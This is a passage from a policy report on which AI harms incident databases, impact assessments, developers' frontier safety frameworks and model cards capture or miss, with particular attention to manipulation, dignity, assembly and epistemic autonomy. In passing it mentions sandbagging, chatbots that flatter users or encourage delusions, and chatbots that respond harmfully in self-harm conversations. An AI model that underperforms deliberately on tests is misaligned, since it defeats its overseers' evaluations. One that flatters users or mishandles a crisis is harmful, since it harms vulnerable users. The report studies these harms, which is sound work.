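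The public may not learn much from these reports either. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, require reports only from a handful of leading developers, and only about catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with compulsory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. For most harms, then, researchers will still depend on databases built from news coverage.

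### The labels for harm

Of the three databases, AIAAIC has the most detailed published list of harms. Its human rights group includes discrimination, privacy loss, dignity loss, and loss of freedom of assembly or association. The group has no label for freedom of thought. The closest label is "coercion/manipulation", which AIAAIC classifies as a psychological harm.

In 2024, Abercrombie and colleagues compared their list of harms with others and found that the OECD and CSET frameworks both covered human rights but neither had a category for autonomy. AIAAIC has an autonomy category and a separate label for over-reliance.

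A suitable label can still have a definition that excludes the case in hand.

| AIAAIC label | What the definition covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity loss | Disrespect or a perceived loss of value that leads to withdrawal, lost relationships or public stigma | A widower who can't find out why software refused his claim, but who carries on with his life |
| Loss of freedom of assembly or association | Restrictions on people's right to come together or join a group | A march that nobody restricts but fewer people join |
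| Chilling effect | Self-censorship among "democratic actors such as journalists, advocates and judges" | A hospital porter who stays away from a march |
| Over-reliance | Unfettered or obsessive belief in a system, with effects such as a lack of critical thinking | A million careful users who all get the same answer |

A search found no count of the AIAAIC entries labelled for dignity, assembly, discrimination or privacy, so it is unclear whether the two less familiar labels, dignity and assembly, are used regularly. Abercrombie and colleagues tested their list on only 39 incidents, to see whether different people would choose the same labels.

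A count of harm labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID) would partly reflect which entries people had time to label, as well as which harms those entries describe. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the labels are optional and that most entries contain only basic facts, such as the date, the system and who was harmed.

### Six filters

A harm must pass through six filters to reach an incident database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The table applies these filters to two of the harms discussed earlier.

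| Filter | A fake nude picture of a classmate | A porter who stays away from a march |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The victim sees the picture | Nobody notices one missing marcher |
| Attribution: someone recognises that AI was involved | The app is made for this purpose | The porter tells friends it looked like rain |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Pupils have copies on their phones | The porter writes nothing down |
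| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | Parents go to the police and the press | There is nothing to pass on |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Many newspapers run the story | There is no story |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | The harm and the victim are clear | An editor might see only a personal choice |

Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound across all six. In an invented example, two kinds of harm each happen 10,000 times. The first has a 90% chance of passing each filter, so about 5,300 cases reach the database (10,000 × 0.9⁶). The second has a 30% chance, so about 7 cases do (10,000 × 0.3⁶). Anyone who judged by the records would think the first harm was over 700 times as common as the second.

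Improving one filter would not help much. If a new complaints form raised the second harm's chance of disclosure from 30% to 90%, the database would have about 22 cases instead of 7.

The calculation may overstate the loss because it treats the filters as independent. A harm that passes one filter may be more likely to pass the next. A court case, for example, creates a record, makes it public and attracts journalists.

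Mengesha and colleagues give bias cases that reach court only a moderate chance of inclusion in incident databases. One of their examples of a harm with a low chance is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

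### 1,331 incidents involving children

The closest thing to a count of harms across all three databases concerns children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For each, they recorded the main harm to an individual child, the main harm to wider society and the failure most directly involved.

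| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% | Use that violated the norms of the setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Faults in the model or software | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

If these figures are roughly right, a provider that tests only its model will miss most of what goes wrong, which supports the AI Act's decision to make deployers assess their own use. But the researchers often disagreed about the type of failure. Their agreement score was 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions.

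The harms in incident databases look very different from those in impact assessments. The largest category, "representation, dignity and social identity", has 475 incidents. Individual privacy has 75, and Jiao and colleagues recorded discrimination across a whole population only three times.

However, the dignity category is much narrower than its name suggests. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 475 incidents, and the researchers never recorded the harm to an individual child as dehumanisation, objectification or stigmatisation. A fake sexual image easily passes most of the six filters, but when a school lets software judge its pupils without listening to them, there is nothing as shocking to report.

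Dehumanisation may also have a count of zero partly because the method allowed only one individual harm per incident. At a school in the Baltimore area, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded a loss of rights and freedoms. Most people would find the experience humiliating too, but they could not record a second harm.

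Jiao and colleagues warn that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, rarely produce an event to report and are probably undercounted. In one of their cases, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. The researchers recorded the harm as loss of life, and the relationship with the chatbot appears only as the type of failure. Children who become just as dependent but come to no physical harm will seldom appear in incident databases.

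Every incident reached the researchers through a third party, such as a journalist, a regulator or a lawyer, and none of the reports includes a child's own account.

### What people say on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, working at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then built 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts, without starting from any existing list of risks or rights.

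Nearly half the posts (45%) express ordinary frustration with a product. A post could belong to several categories, and some of the other totals are closer to this report's subject:

| Category or subcategory | Posts |
|---|---|
| Psychological distress, all kinds | 82,024 |
| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 |
| Privacy, all kinds | 73,815 |
| Surveillance and monitoring | 21,638 |
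| Bias and unfairness, all kinds | 70,157 |
| Discrimination against demographic groups | 5,546 |

Harms often show up in online posts before they show up in incident reports. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a chatbot model that some users had grown attached to, and posts about grief surged within days. An incident database might well have omitted this, since the company had only updated its product.

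None of the 47 subcategories is about dignity, although some of the posts are. One rejected job applicant said it felt dehumanising to be filtered out without even being able to greet anyone. The model classified this as bias in hiring, but the complaint would be just as strong if the software had treated every applicant that way. Someone who looked only at the totals would count it as more evidence of bias.

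Chilling effects, in which people give up something lawful because they fear being watched, are similarly hard to find. The description of the surveillance category mentions them, but the category has no separate total for them. Its posts range from unease about smart speakers to a worker who quit on the first day after learning that AI was monitoring staff.

The 19,100 posts about dependency and over-reliance are the most useful for studying epistemic autonomy, because they suggest that some people notice when they rely on a chatbot too much. But users who are content and have stopped checking the chatbot's answers have no reason to write such a post.

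Reddit makes disclosure much easier, because people can post without persuading a journalist to listen, but they must still detect the harm and attribute it to AI. The researchers told the model to reject posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool, so it might have rejected a post about avoiding a march "because of the cameras". In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the model had selected were not really about harm from AI.

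Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts are about harm to the writer, so harms spread across society rarely appear. When Rowe and colleagues compared their list with the 24 risks in an expert list from MIT, theirs fully covered 13 and partly covered eight, including loss of human agency and autonomy. It missed three: environmental damage, the concentration of power, and the welfare of AI systems.

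### Asking a narrower question

Reported incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. To separate these explanations, Mengesha and colleagues propose a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure separately, and compares two periods.

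Their main example is how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They used published figures on chatbot use to estimate that users sought this support in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded harmfully in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. They call this pattern "mitigating" because conversations became safer on average, even though the total harm increased.

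The totals are probably too high because Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's rates of bad responses in especially challenging conversations and applied them to all conversations about self-harm, on every company's chatbot. The trend is more reliable than the totals, since an error of the same size in both years cancels out. Even so, after allowing for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%.

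Analysts using the method should give no estimate when the evidence is so poor that the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. This rule is sensible because it distinguishes a harm that someone looked for and could not measure from one that nobody considered. But the method cannot discover new harms, since somebody has to think of a harm before asking about it.

To measure a chilling effect, an analyst could ask how many Londoners each year considered joining a march where police used facial recognition but stayed away because of it. The analyst has to measure exposure by the number who considered going. The number who marched falls as the cameras frighten more people away, so using it would make the cameras appear to affect fewer people.

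No database lists people who considered joining a march, so the analyst would need a survey. Suppose 2,000 Londoners answer, 200 of them considered going, and 16 of those 200 say the cameras kept them at home. That is 8%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the survey would probably miss a rise to 10% the next year. People may also exaggerate how much cameras deter them. That wouldn't distort the trend if they exaggerated equally every year, but a well-publicised court case could easily change what they say. The method could therefore detect a large change in deterrence, but probably not a gradual one.

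Measuring how often a harm occurs is more promising for epistemic autonomy, at least for individuals. An analyst could measure, for example, the share of a chatbot's wrong answers about tenancy law that users accept without checking. A company could estimate the number of wrong answers by having lawyers review a sample of conversations. It can't see whether users open a book or ring a friend, so it would also need volunteers who agreed to share what they did next. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations already comes close to this, because it reports harmful conversations as a share of all those examined. Repeating the study every year with the same method would show a trend.

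Counting incidents misses losses that exist only across a population. If a million tenants receive the same answer and each checks it carefully, no conversation contains a harmful event to count. Measuring how varied people's ideas are, instead of counting incidents, might detect the loss.

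## What developers' risk lists and model cards cover

The companies that build AI models can look for harms before anyone reports an incident, and they can study far more conversations than a database editor sees. They write about risk in frontier safety frameworks, usage policies and model cards. Leading companies publish a longer version of the model card, often called a system card. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model. Developers also use content categories to specify what filtering software should block.

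A harm that is missing from one document may appear in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic researchers helped carry out the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, which measured how often the chatbot might distort people's beliefs. The company therefore has evidence about epistemic autonomy, although its scaling policy sets no threshold for it. That policy guides decisions about developing and releasing models, while a research finding affects a release only if somebody chooses to act on it.

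Usage policies have a different limit, because they apply only to what customers do. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Psychological Manipulation and Deceptive Content* records a clause in Anthropic's policy that bans uses such as influence operations, and customers who break the policy can lose access. The clause covers a company that builds a manipulative product with Claude, but not a chatbot that agrees with everything a tenant suspects, because no customer has broken a rule.

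Content categories usually apply to a single request or answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts who reviewed existing lists. Typical content categories include violent crime, hate, self-harm and defamation. The experts' summary has separate entries for bias and privacy but none for dignity or freedom of assembly. A filter can catch a defamatory sentence, but it would miss any harm caused by a million people receiving the same sensible answer.

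### What the frontier frameworks include

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. A separate compliance document covers more risks, including cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's transparency page (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets legal requirements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a Meta framework dated July 2025, which focuses on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

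The table applies the levels of visibility to these frameworks. "No category" means the developer does not list the harm as a risk to assess, even if it mentions the subject in passing.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Considered, in the compliance document | Named, with a method of assessment still at an early stage | Considered, with a provisional threshold | No category |
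| Epistemic autonomy | No category | No category | Considered only where manipulation could cause severe harm | No category |
| Bias, privacy, freedom of assembly, dignity | No category | No category | No category | No category |

These frontier frameworks leave out bias and privacy as well as dignity and assembly. Developers evidently did not start with the familiar harms and forget the rest, so the absence of dignity from a framework is weak evidence that its developer overlooked it.

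No Chinese company appears in the table because the best-known ones had not published a framework when researchers last compared them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that Zhipu AI and MiniMax had promised one at a 2024 international summit in Seoul but had not published it. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one. These companies may still assess risks internally, but outsiders cannot check which risks.

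Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they chose those and not others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on whether such capabilities will arise and cause harm is still immature. Giving a reason is better than omitting harms without explanation, because readers can dispute it. However, the same reason would exclude most of the harms in this report, since research on them is often even less mature.

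### How manipulation left the list and came back

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Under the old rules, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would not release a model above medium risk, so the next rating up would have blocked a release.

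That timing doesn't prove that OpenAI removed the category to avoid being blocked. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it wanted a sharper focus "on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to threats such as AI that copies itself, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks.

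According to The Decoder, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI also created "research categories" for risks that it does not yet understand well or cannot yet test for, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It did not put persuasion in these categories either. Difficulty of measurement seems unlikely to be the reason, because the experiments described earlier measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations.

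Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, it announced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 version of its framework keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

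If a model reached this threshold, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to agree before the company released the model to the public. But the threshold is high. A chatbot that slowly makes tenants less careful about checking legal advice would probably not reach it, since a dispute over a deposit is not a high-stakes context in the sense the company seems to intend.

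Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially, but the company has begun to measure the harm. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers record participants' attitudes, assign participants at random to AI or to a comparison without AI, then record their attitudes again and test their behaviour. The researchers measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it does so. Including behaviour and a comparison without AI makes this a better test than opinion scores alone, but it would still miss a habit that takes a year to form.

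OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in May 2026, but only in its governance framework. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track manipulation, remains the foundation of its approach. The governance framework has three tiers of capability for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

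OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. This is persuasive for influence operations, because a laboratory test can show that a model writes good propaganda but not that 200 fake accounts are posting it. Monitoring is less suited to manipulation that nobody planned. OpenAI defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives examples such as election interference. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusion because it tends to agree with everyone, monitors have no strategy to detect or account to ban.

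### What the EU code requires

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI may explain why manipulation returned. Providers of the most capable models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess four systemic risks in every case:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
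- cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Under the code, a signatory decides whether to develop and release a model by judging whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Manipulation is therefore one of the few harms close to this report's subject that could, in principle, stop a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both include manipulation as a category in the documents they wrote for regulators but not in their voluntary ones. California's frontier AI law also requires a published framework, so the EU code was not the only influence, but only the EU code specifically requires companies to assess manipulation. Regulators can evidently get a company to list a harm, though OpenAI's missing tiers suggest that getting the company to measure it is harder.

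The *Code of Practice* aims for a high level of protection for health, safety, democracy and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, but none of its four compulsory risks is specifically about rights. Rights fall under a further duty to look for other systemic risks. A framework text on the website of METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likewise covers the four compulsory risks and any others that could do widespread damage, including to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

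This open category could suit diffuse harms better than some rights law does. In the Cardiff police camera case, the Court of Appeal refused to add up negligible effects on many people. Systemic risk, by contrast, depends largely on how many people are affected. A small loss of epistemic autonomy among 100 million users could count as large-scale harm to society even if no single user had a strong complaint, while the severe humiliation of one user would not count.

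However, someone at the company has to think of the harm first. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had committed to looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, for example by giving testers no fixed target. No company scored more than 10%. The study covered earlier versions of several frameworks, and Google DeepMind now says it continues to assess whether other risks belong in its framework, but it does not describe how someone would propose one.

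### What 2,672 model cards contain

Model cards give a broader picture, because thousands of developers write them. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined every card available in July 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 461,181 cards, but very little original writing about risk:

- 64,116 cards (14%) had a section related to risk.
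- 9,668 of those sections contained real information. In most of the others, the developer had left the template's instructions in place.
- 2,672 cards remained after the researchers removed copies of the same text, which is about 0.6% of all the cards.

The researchers used a language model to extract the risks from these cards and sort them into seven categories. After merging similar entries, they had 2,863 distinct risks.

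Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the listed risks. Faults and technical limits, such as poor performance on long texts, made up 37%. Misinformation accounted for about 10%, malicious use for 4%, and privacy and security for 3%. Overreliance and the loss of human agency, the category closest to epistemic autonomy, made up less than 2%, as did social, economic and environmental harm.

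Overreliance accounts for less than 2% of the 2,863 entries, or at most 57. Rao and colleagues checked the catalogue by hand and found under 1% of entries in the wrong category. That error rate is low overall, but 1% would be about 29 entries, enough to change the size of such a small category considerably. Even if the category's true size were double, developers would still mention overreliance far less often than bias.

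Privacy's small share is more surprising. It had grown sixfold since 2022 but was still only 3%. Developers may see privacy as the responsibility of whoever collects the users' data, and a person who shares a model on Hugging Face often has no contact with its users. Bias is easier to connect with the model because a developer can find it in the training data or in a test score.

None of the seven categories is called dignity or freedom of assembly. A card that warned about police surveillance of protests would probably fall under malicious use, so readers can't tell from the published shares how many cards mention it. Probably few do, because language models make up 62% of the models on the site, and developers of text models have less reason to think about protests than developers of facial recognition do.

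Most entries are also so vague that they only name a harm. One developer warned that a model "makes mistakes", and another that a video model "outputs realistic faces". The second warning could refer to fraud, fake nude pictures or political deception, and each would need a different safeguard. Some warnings are much more specific, such as one about a bias towards female anime characters, but they seldom explain who might be harmed.

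Few developers fill in the risk section without help, and the share of model cards with such a section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers of many newer models adapt older ones and reuse the original text. If the original developer left out a harm, it may be missing from hundreds of later cards.

These figures are weak evidence about the system cards of the largest companies, which are much longer. Anthropic says its cards include the results of safety tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The catalogue also excludes internal records and predates the current generation of models.

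### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues compared the model cards with an edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository that contained 967 risks from 43 published lists, and with the AI Incident Database, which then held 869 incidents. For this comparison, they counted every mention in the model cards, including repeated text.

| Category | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
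|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical faults | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Overreliance and human agency make up 7% of the risks researchers list, more than ten times their share among developers. Overreliance and unsafe use account for 4%, and loss of agency and autonomy for 3%, or about 29 risks in the edition that Rao and colleagues used. These are shares of all risks, not of all lists, so one long list of security problems can make autonomy look rarer than it is. The repository has since grown, and the shares may have shifted.

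Overreliance causes only 2% of the harm recorded in the incident database, but this doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it or that developers are right to say so little. The database depends on news reports, and people who have stopped checking a chatbot's answers don't make news. Rao and colleagues similarly think that researchers are looking ahead, because harms to society take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

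The incidents are better evidence of harms that occur but that developers rarely mention. Malicious use accounts for 22% of incidents, and most of that is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to take money from immigrants in Canada. Developers mention malicious use in only 4% of cases. Incident databases should detect fraud fairly well, since victims lose money and often complain.

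In an incident database, "manipulation" often means a scam, while in the frontier frameworks it means an attempt to swing an election or change behaviour on a large scale. Neither meaning includes a chatbot that gradually leaves its users less able to judge evidence, so a company could work hard to prevent manipulation in either sense without considering epistemic autonomy.

Rao and colleagues recommend that developers use published risk lists as "cheatsheets" when they write a model card. That should help with overreliance and privacy, which are among the seven MIT categories, but it would help less with dignity, which the categories leave out.

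### A form with a row for dignity

A form from Microsoft for modelling harms shows that a company can put these rights in front of its staff. It has ten rows in four groups:

| Group | Types of harm |
|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical or infrastructure damage; emotional or psychological distress |
| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Infringement on human rights | Dignity loss; liberty loss; privacy loss; environmental impact |
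| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation; social detriment |

Staff consider the severity, scale, probability and frequency of each harm and rate its potential as low, moderate or high. In Microsoft's example, the ratings are moderate for dignity, low for liberty, and high for privacy and manipulation.

Separating severity from scale helps an assessor record diffuse harms, such as when a system does each person very little harm but affects a whole country. The Catalan form does not rate severity and scale separately for harms to society.

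Bias has no row of its own, so an assessor would have to record a biased hiring tool under opportunity loss, or perhaps dignity loss. That may be an advantage, because it makes the assessor describe what happens to the people who lose out. Freedom of assembly has no row either, though it could fit under liberty loss or social detriment. Freedom of thought might be recorded under manipulation, but that would not cover an employer who penalises staff for views that software has inferred.

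Microsoft says the ratings come from a qualitative assessment, which it uses to set priorities. The form gets staff to consider dignity but not to measure it. The blank form and one example don't show how carefully Microsoft's teams fill it in.

### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons for keeping frontier frameworks short. One is that some mistakes allow no second attempt. A company can correct a chatbot's bad advice about deposits a week later, but a correction comes too late if the chatbot has helped someone release a dangerous virus. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize the frameworks in other respects, accept that learning from accidents, the usual way to improve safety, may not work for harms like this.

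A long list of risks could also weaken the commitments attached to it. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk rather than expand to address every obligation. A company that promised to hold back any model that might offend someone's dignity would probably either never release a model or stop taking the promise seriously.

A developer may also know too little about how people will use its model. François and colleagues argue that nobody can assure the safety of AI without considering an intended use. For example, whether facial recognition deters people from marching depends on where the police put the cameras, what they announce and how long they keep the data. The software's developer mostly cannot assess these things but the police can, which is a good reason to cover freedom of assembly in the deployer's assessment.

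Not seeing how a model is used is a weaker reason for leaving out epistemic autonomy, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their own chatbots and can see how people use them. The deployer's assessment won't cover the harm either, because Article 27 does not require a FRIA from a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. If the company's framework has no category for the harm and its research on the subject is optional, perhaps nobody has a duty to examine it.

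Developers also argue from marginal risk, meaning the harm a new model adds beyond what existing models already make possible. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, holding back its own model would protect few people. Anthropic uses a related argument to explain why it no longer promises to reach certain safety standards regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances.

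Marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what is already available, is a reasonable measure for dangerous instructions. If four chatbots already explain how to make a poison, a fifth explanation adds little. The measure works less well when a harm depends on how many people use similar products. Suppose five companies each have 20 million users, and all five chatbots make people slightly worse at checking facts. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its chatbot would leave its users no better off, because they would switch to another one. By that reasoning, no company adds any harm, even though the five chatbots together affect 100 million people.

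Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic says that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. That is a good reason for the industry to agree on safeguards against the loss of epistemic autonomy rather than leave the subject to each company.

### What a severity threshold leaves out

Critics can argue that the frameworks exclude diffuse harm by design, regardless of the evidence. OpenAI's five criteria are a good test of that argument because a risk must meet all of them. The table shows how an assessor might reasonably apply them to two harms.

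| Criterion | AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Users gradually stop checking a chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, by comparing what novices can do with and without AI | Partly, but researchers disagree about what to measure |
| Severe | Yes, it could kill many people | Slight for most individuals, possibly serious for a society |
| New | Yes, if AI adds to what a search engine provides | Disputed, because people also defer to books and experts |
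| Immediate or irreversible | Yes | Not immediate, and nobody knows whether it is reversible |

The second harm clearly meets only one of the five criteria and is doubtful on the other four. Better research could settle some of these doubts. But because the harm is not immediate, it would qualify only if researchers proved that people cannot recover from it, which they could hardly do before it happened.

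OpenAI's governance framework has a similar problem. The severe harms it covers include a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. If 300 million people each lost $5 a year by following wrong advice they would once have checked, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single incident would account for more than a few dollars. A fall in attendance at lawful marches, however large, would not reach the threshold either, since it need not kill anyone or damage any property.

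OpenAI gives these figures only as examples. It also lists manipulation as a systemic risk, although a manipulated election might cause no deaths. The threshold can therefore include some harms that kill no one. It mostly excludes harms that have no distinct event and no culprit.

Google DeepMind says that the risk of manipulation does not justify very costly measures to stop people stealing the model, because manipulation would do harm at a "lower velocity" than some other risks and society can develop defences. This reasoning is sensible for theft, but as a general rule it assumes that somebody will notice a slow harm in time to respond. The incident databases are poor at detecting slow harms, and most companies have not committed to looking for them.

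François and colleagues think, more broadly, that existing risk lists probably overrepresent developers' views, and that discussion focuses too much on people who use AI and too little on people affected by its decisions. Their examples include policing and software that decides who is poor enough for benefits. A list built around users could easily miss a widower who is refused a funeral payment by such software, because he never chose to use AI. But the group found it hard to follow its own advice. It left the effects of AI on work, education and the information people rely on for later research, and concentrated on direct harms that developers could already reduce.

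A focus on severe or emerging risks need not exclude autonomy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their international report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had addressed, but included a section on human autonomy. The companies could presumably cover autonomy too.

Developers could address a gradual loss of judgement in users with lighter safeguards than those for biological weapons. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a set of lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, with proportionate safeguards. So far these cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but the company says it may add others. A lower threshold for manipulation could require it to check, before each major release, whether users still notice when the model is wrong.

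## Why these harms are left out

An explanation of why these records omit some harms should also explain why they include others. For example, if assessors leave harms out because they are hard to measure, the harms they include should be easy to measure. The right to education is a useful test case because none of the education practitioners FRA interviewed named it, even though the law mentions it and a child placed in the wrong reading group has parents who can complain.

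### The law does not name the harm

Assessors may take their list of harms from the law, in which case they will probably miss harms that the law doesn't name.

Article 27 of the AI Act names no rights, but recital 48 mentions 17. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) matches these to 23 articles of the EU Charter, seven of which cover workers' rights. The 23 include dignity and freedom of assembly but not freedom of thought or the right to asylum. Epistemic autonomy is also missing, since no Charter article protects it by name. Lasek-Markey and Hogan consider the list incomplete and argue that AI could affect nearly all the substantive rights in the Charter.

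The practitioners in FRA's study named 8 of the 23 listed Charter articles (35%) but only 1 of the other 27 (4%), the one on older people. This difference seems to support the explanation, though legislators and practitioners may simply have thought of the same obvious problems. Practitioners also missed 15 of the listed articles, including those on education, dignity and assembly. If a mention in a recital made much difference, they should have named dignity and assembly more often than freedom of thought, which is not listed, but they named none of the three.

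Developers' treatment of manipulation under the EU code suggests that a binding duty works better than merely mentioning a harm. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the AI Act sets no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27, which requires a FRIA. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, so a manager with time for only one careful assessment would sensibly choose the DPIA.

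### There is no accepted measure

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) argue in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* that impact assessments rely too heavily on metrics. Some impacts are easy to count because they involve material objects, while effects on human rights are harder and more expensive to measure. If this is why harms are left out, assessments should start to include a harm once someone can quantify it.

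Whether a harm can be measured only partly explains whether assessments include it. The explanation fits bias, which auditors can measure with the impact ratio. But privacy appears in nearly every assessment without any equivalent ratio, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework although researchers can measure it well.

The lack of a measure matters more after an assessor has named the harm. An assessor who worries that police cameras will deter people from joining marches can record that concern without any figures, but can't easily tell whether a new safeguard has reduced the problem.

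Better indicators would help. The UN human rights office, whose advice Lasek-Markey and Hogan describe, recommends working out what a right requires, then checking structures, processes and outcomes. For the widower whose funeral payment was refused by software, an assessor could check whether a rule entitles applicants to reasons, how many refusal letters give them, and how many wrongly refused applicants eventually get their money. The office stresses that such indicators add to a qualitative assessment but cannot replace it.

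Indicators are also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a benefits office required to connect every caller to a human within five minutes could meet the target by hiring people who answer promptly but have no power to change a decision.

### There is no event and no complainant

Organisations often learn about a harm because someone complains, sues or talks to a journalist. They are unlikely to learn this way about a harm with no date and no obvious victim. Such a harm will also fail most of the six filters it must pass to enter an incident database.

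If this explanation is correct, even the records for a single right should include the forms of harm that produce an event and miss the rest. The incidents involving children fit this well, because almost all the dignity cases among them concerned sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Assembly follows a similar pattern. Unlike Nikolay Glukhin, a hospital porter who stays away from a march has no arrest to challenge in court.

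The lack of an event explains a good deal about what incident databases leave out, but less about impact assessments, which are supposed to predict harm before anyone complains. Frontier safety frameworks cover AI-assisted biological weapons without waiting for an attack, perhaps because an attack is so easy to picture. Assessors also overlook harms to people who could complain, such as the parents of a child in the wrong reading group. The lack of an event affects impact assessments mainly through the past cases that assessors learn from.

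### Engineers and data protection staff do the assessing

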